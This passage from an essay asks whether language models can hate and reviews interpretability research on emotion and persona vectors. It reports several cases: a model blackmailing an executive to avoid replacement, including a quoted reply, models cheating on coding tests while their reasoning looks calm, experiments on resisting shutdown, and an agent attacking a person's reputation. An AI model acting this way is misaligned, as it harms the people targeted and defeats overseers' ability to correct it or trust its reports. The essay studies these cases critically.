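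*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises the original discoverers for referring only vaguely to a "malicious persona". The later experiments are more specific, and they point to several traits rather than a single hateful character. One feature in Gemma 2 produced the declaration "One world, one people, all worshipping me", while another produced rigid moralising about men and women. Most of the effective features concerned the pursuit of power and control. Someone who wants the whole world to worship him is dangerous, but he may not hate anyone, since he needs people to worship him.

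The same caution applies to persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a network's activity that corresponds to a character trait, and researchers can find it without a sparse autoencoder. One of the traits was "evil", which is much broader than hatred because it also covers someone who tortures for money. Developers could use how far a model's activity points in the evil direction as a warning that something is wrong, but they couldn't learn from it whom the model hated, if anyone.

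### Emotion concepts that change behaviour

The most detailed evidence about emotions comes from Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), who studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models. For each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "desperate" and "hostile", they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character feeling that emotion. They recorded the network's average activity as it processed the stories for one emotion and subtracted its average across all the emotions. They call the resulting pattern an emotion vector.

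The vectors respond to meaning and not only to emotional words. In one test, researchers changed only the dose in a message from a user who mentioned taking a painkiller and asked for advice. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

The vectors also affect what the model chooses. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64 and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Activities that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low. When the researchers amplified this vector while the model was processing an activity, the activity's score fell by 303 points on average. By the usual chess formula, an activity that the model had chosen over another half the time would then be chosen about 15 per cent of the time.

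This is some evidence of a negative evaluation inside the model, but the evaluation is of a task. Similarly, a woman who feels hostile when her manager mentions a spreadsheet may just not want to work on it.

The experiments on blackmail come closer to hostility towards a person. An early, unreleased version of the model played an email assistant called Alex at a fictional company. It learned from the company's emails that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In a set of similar scenarios, it resorted to blackmail 22 per cent of the time. Amplifying the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and amplifying "calm" lowered it. When the researchers suppressed "calm", the model wrote in one reply, "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." Anthropic reports that the released model rarely blackmails anyone.

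The researchers also set programming tasks that the model couldn't complete honestly, such as adding up a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. Amplifying "desperate" made the model more likely to cheat with a trick that passed the tests without solving the problem. Sometimes its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical, with no sign of desperation in the text.

A desperate blackmailer wants to save himself, so none of this is hatred. A moderate increase in the "angry" vector made blackmail more common, but after a large increase the model revealed the affair to the whole company. This destroyed its leverage, so the harm could no longer help it avoid replacement and looks a little like harm for its own sake.

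There are less dramatic explanations, though. Angry people in stories often ruin their own plans, and a model that has learned how they behave may do the same. A large artificial change to a network might also make it worse at planning. Even if the model did want to hurt the executive, it might have wanted to punish him for the affair, which would be more like anger than hatred. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to test whether the model looks for another way to harm him when they block the first, and whether it behaves differently after learning that the affair was a false rumour.

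### What mental language adds

Summerfield and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, think researchers are too quick to describe such behaviour in mental terms. Their paper came out before the study of emotion concepts and is mainly about "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers don't want. They compare research on scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

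Attempts to teach chimpanzees sign language seemed to be going very well. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Then Herb Terrace, who was training a chimpanzee called Nim, analysed video recordings of the sessions and discovered that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs, nearly all of them repeated requests for an orange. Terrace's colleagues had relied on striking anecdotes and hadn't tested duller explanations.

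Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in work on AI. In some experiments, researchers tell a model to achieve a goal no matter what and then tell it to shut itself down. If it sometimes carries on, they report that it resists being shut down. But a model given conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend might waver in the same way, and nobody would find that frightening, because the menace comes from the story around the conflict. Summerfield and colleagues make a similar complaint about blackmail experiments, whose designers had ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under heavy pressure.

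This is a good reason not to treat the 22 per cent figure as an estimate of how often a model would blackmail people in ordinary use. It is a weaker objection to the steering results, because Sofroniew and colleagues compared the same model in the same scenarios with and without steering, so if the scenarios encouraged blackmail, they did so in both conditions.

Anthropic agrees that people shouldn't take a model's emotional remarks at face value, but argues that avoiding mental language altogether has drawbacks. When its researchers describe a model as "desperate", they mean a measurable pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to cheat. Someone who refused to use the word might not look for the pattern, and might miss the cheating that took place while the model's reasoning appeared calm.

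Both sides have a point. "Desperate" is a useful name for a pattern if the researchers who use it have shown what the pattern does. That defence would not yet justify a headline saying that Claude hated an executive. "Hates" implies a lasting attitude towards someone whom the model regards as bad and wants harmed, and nobody has found a pattern with all of these features.

### Text, role or functional state

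Suppose that a language model tells a user, during an ordinary conversation, that it hates them. On the most deflationary reading, the remark is only text. Freire and colleagues use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for people's tendency to see a mind behind any words that resemble human speech, much as they see faces in clouds. People did this even with ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot. On this reading, the remark meets none of the five conditions of hatred. The word "you" doesn't pick out a target for the model, and the sentence doesn't express any evaluation, desire, feeling or lasting attitude that the model has.

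This account may explain some stray remarks, but it does not explain all hostile output. Researchers can change how often models blackmail people or give vicious answers by altering particular patterns inside the models, and these patterns have consistent effects across many situations. The words come from something more organised than a chance resemblance to human speech, even if it isn't a mind.

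Another reading is that the model is playing a role. Summerfield and colleagues call language models "role play machines" and compare them to an actor who can convincingly play a gangster. When the gangster kneecaps his rivals, the audience can't infer what the actor wants or how he will behave at home. A character can meet all five conditions within a story, as AM does in Harlan Ellison's, even if whoever plays the part meets none of them. This reading explains much of the evidence, including the fictional villains behind some of the features and the effect of the agent's personality file.

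Shambaugh accepts that agents like the one that attacked him are playing characters, but thinks this is irrelevant. He writes that if a man breaks into your house, it doesn't matter whether the man is a career criminal or "just someone trying out the lifestyle". The damage is the same either way, but the difference matters for predicting what comes next, because someone who is only trying out burglary may be easier to talk out of it. Shambaugh relied on such a difference himself. In *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, he explains that he was never afraid because he knew there was no unhinged, angry person behind the rant.

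The comparison with an actor has a weakness, however. An actor has desires of his own that explain why he took the part and when he will stop. Summerfield and colleagues themselves doubt that a language model has a single identity that could be pretending to be someone else, so there may be no separate desires behind the role. A model can also actually do the harm its role calls for, while an actor only pretends to.

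The remaining reading is that the model has a functional state that has some of the effects of hatred. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of an emotional person and depend on internal representations of the emotion. They stress that this doesn't imply that the model feels anything. The reading is compatible with role-play, since Anthropic compares the model to a method actor who has to get inside a character's head, and an actor who works himself into a rage for a role may do real damage.

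On this reading, the evidence supports some of the five conditions more than others. The "hostile" vector acts a little like a negative evaluation, since it makes the model disfavor whatever option it is processing. The effect of extreme anger is weak evidence of harm done for its own sake. Whether a model has feelings is unknown, but hatred probably does not require them. There is less evidence of a stable target or of persistence.

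### A stable target and a lasting attitude

An active "hostile" emotion vector would not by itself show who was hostile, or to whom. Sofroniew and colleagues built each emotion vector by averaging over stories about many characters and situations, which removes whatever was particular to any one of them. The same "hostile" vector therefore applies to a man who loathes his brother and to a woman whose neighbour has parked across her drive. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector became active when the model processed the executive's pleas to keep his affair quiet, and again when the model was deciding what to do about its own replacement.

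A model must have some way of connecting an emotion with the right people, or it couldn't write a coherent quarrel. Its replies don't just echo a user's mood. When the mood of a user's message didn't suit a reply, the vectors at the end of the message were only weakly correlated (0.11) with those just before the answer. But keeping track of who is angry with whom during a conversation is much less than having a settled view of someone.

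The vectors do not persist either. They represent whatever emotion is relevant to the words the model is processing or about to produce. After the model decided to blackmail the executive and went back to routine emails, the "desperate" vector returned to its normal level. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting activity that amounted to the assistant's own emotional state, but they point out that a model can still track such a state using earlier parts of the text. A grudge could therefore last as long as a conversation, though the user targeted by a hateful remark could end the grudge by starting a new conversation.

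Fine-tuning could make hostility last longer, because it changes the network's weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next. A model that had come to call for the end of humanity would have a target of a sort, since people can hate a whole group. But even in Vetter and colleagues' most affected model, about two thirds of the replies to the same few questions were not misaligned. A person who hates might hide his views from some people, but whether he held them wouldn't depend on a random draw.

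The change may also be shallow. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is very sensitive to minor features of the training data. At first, a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but this depended largely on the length of the replies. Once the researchers had made the lengths similar, they could make models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. They also found little evidence of a stable change inside the network. Hatred that several rounds of training could switch on and off would be unlike Pam's, which no argument or apology was likely to end. Someone might reply, though, that retraining a network is more like brain surgery than persuasion.

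An agent's memory is a more worrying source of persistence. According to its personality file, the agent that attacked Shambaugh woke up fresh each session and its files were its memory. The file the operator published doesn't mention Shambaugh. But suppose the agent had added that he was an enemy of all AI systems and that it should damage his reputation whenever it could. Each new session would then begin with a target, a low opinion of him and the aim of harming him, even if the operator switched to another company's model.

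If the operator had written that line, the aim would be the operator's and the agent would be a tool for carrying it out. If the agent had written it after a quarrel, without anyone's encouragement, it would be harder to say whose grudge it was. The agent might only be following the line, as someone with severe amnesia might follow a note in his own handwriting without knowing why he wrote it. Researchers could test this by deleting the line and leaving the record of the quarrel. An agent that was only following the line would stop. It would be much harder to distinguish the agent from a hater if it read the record, came to the same view of Shambaugh and started looking for ways to hurt him.
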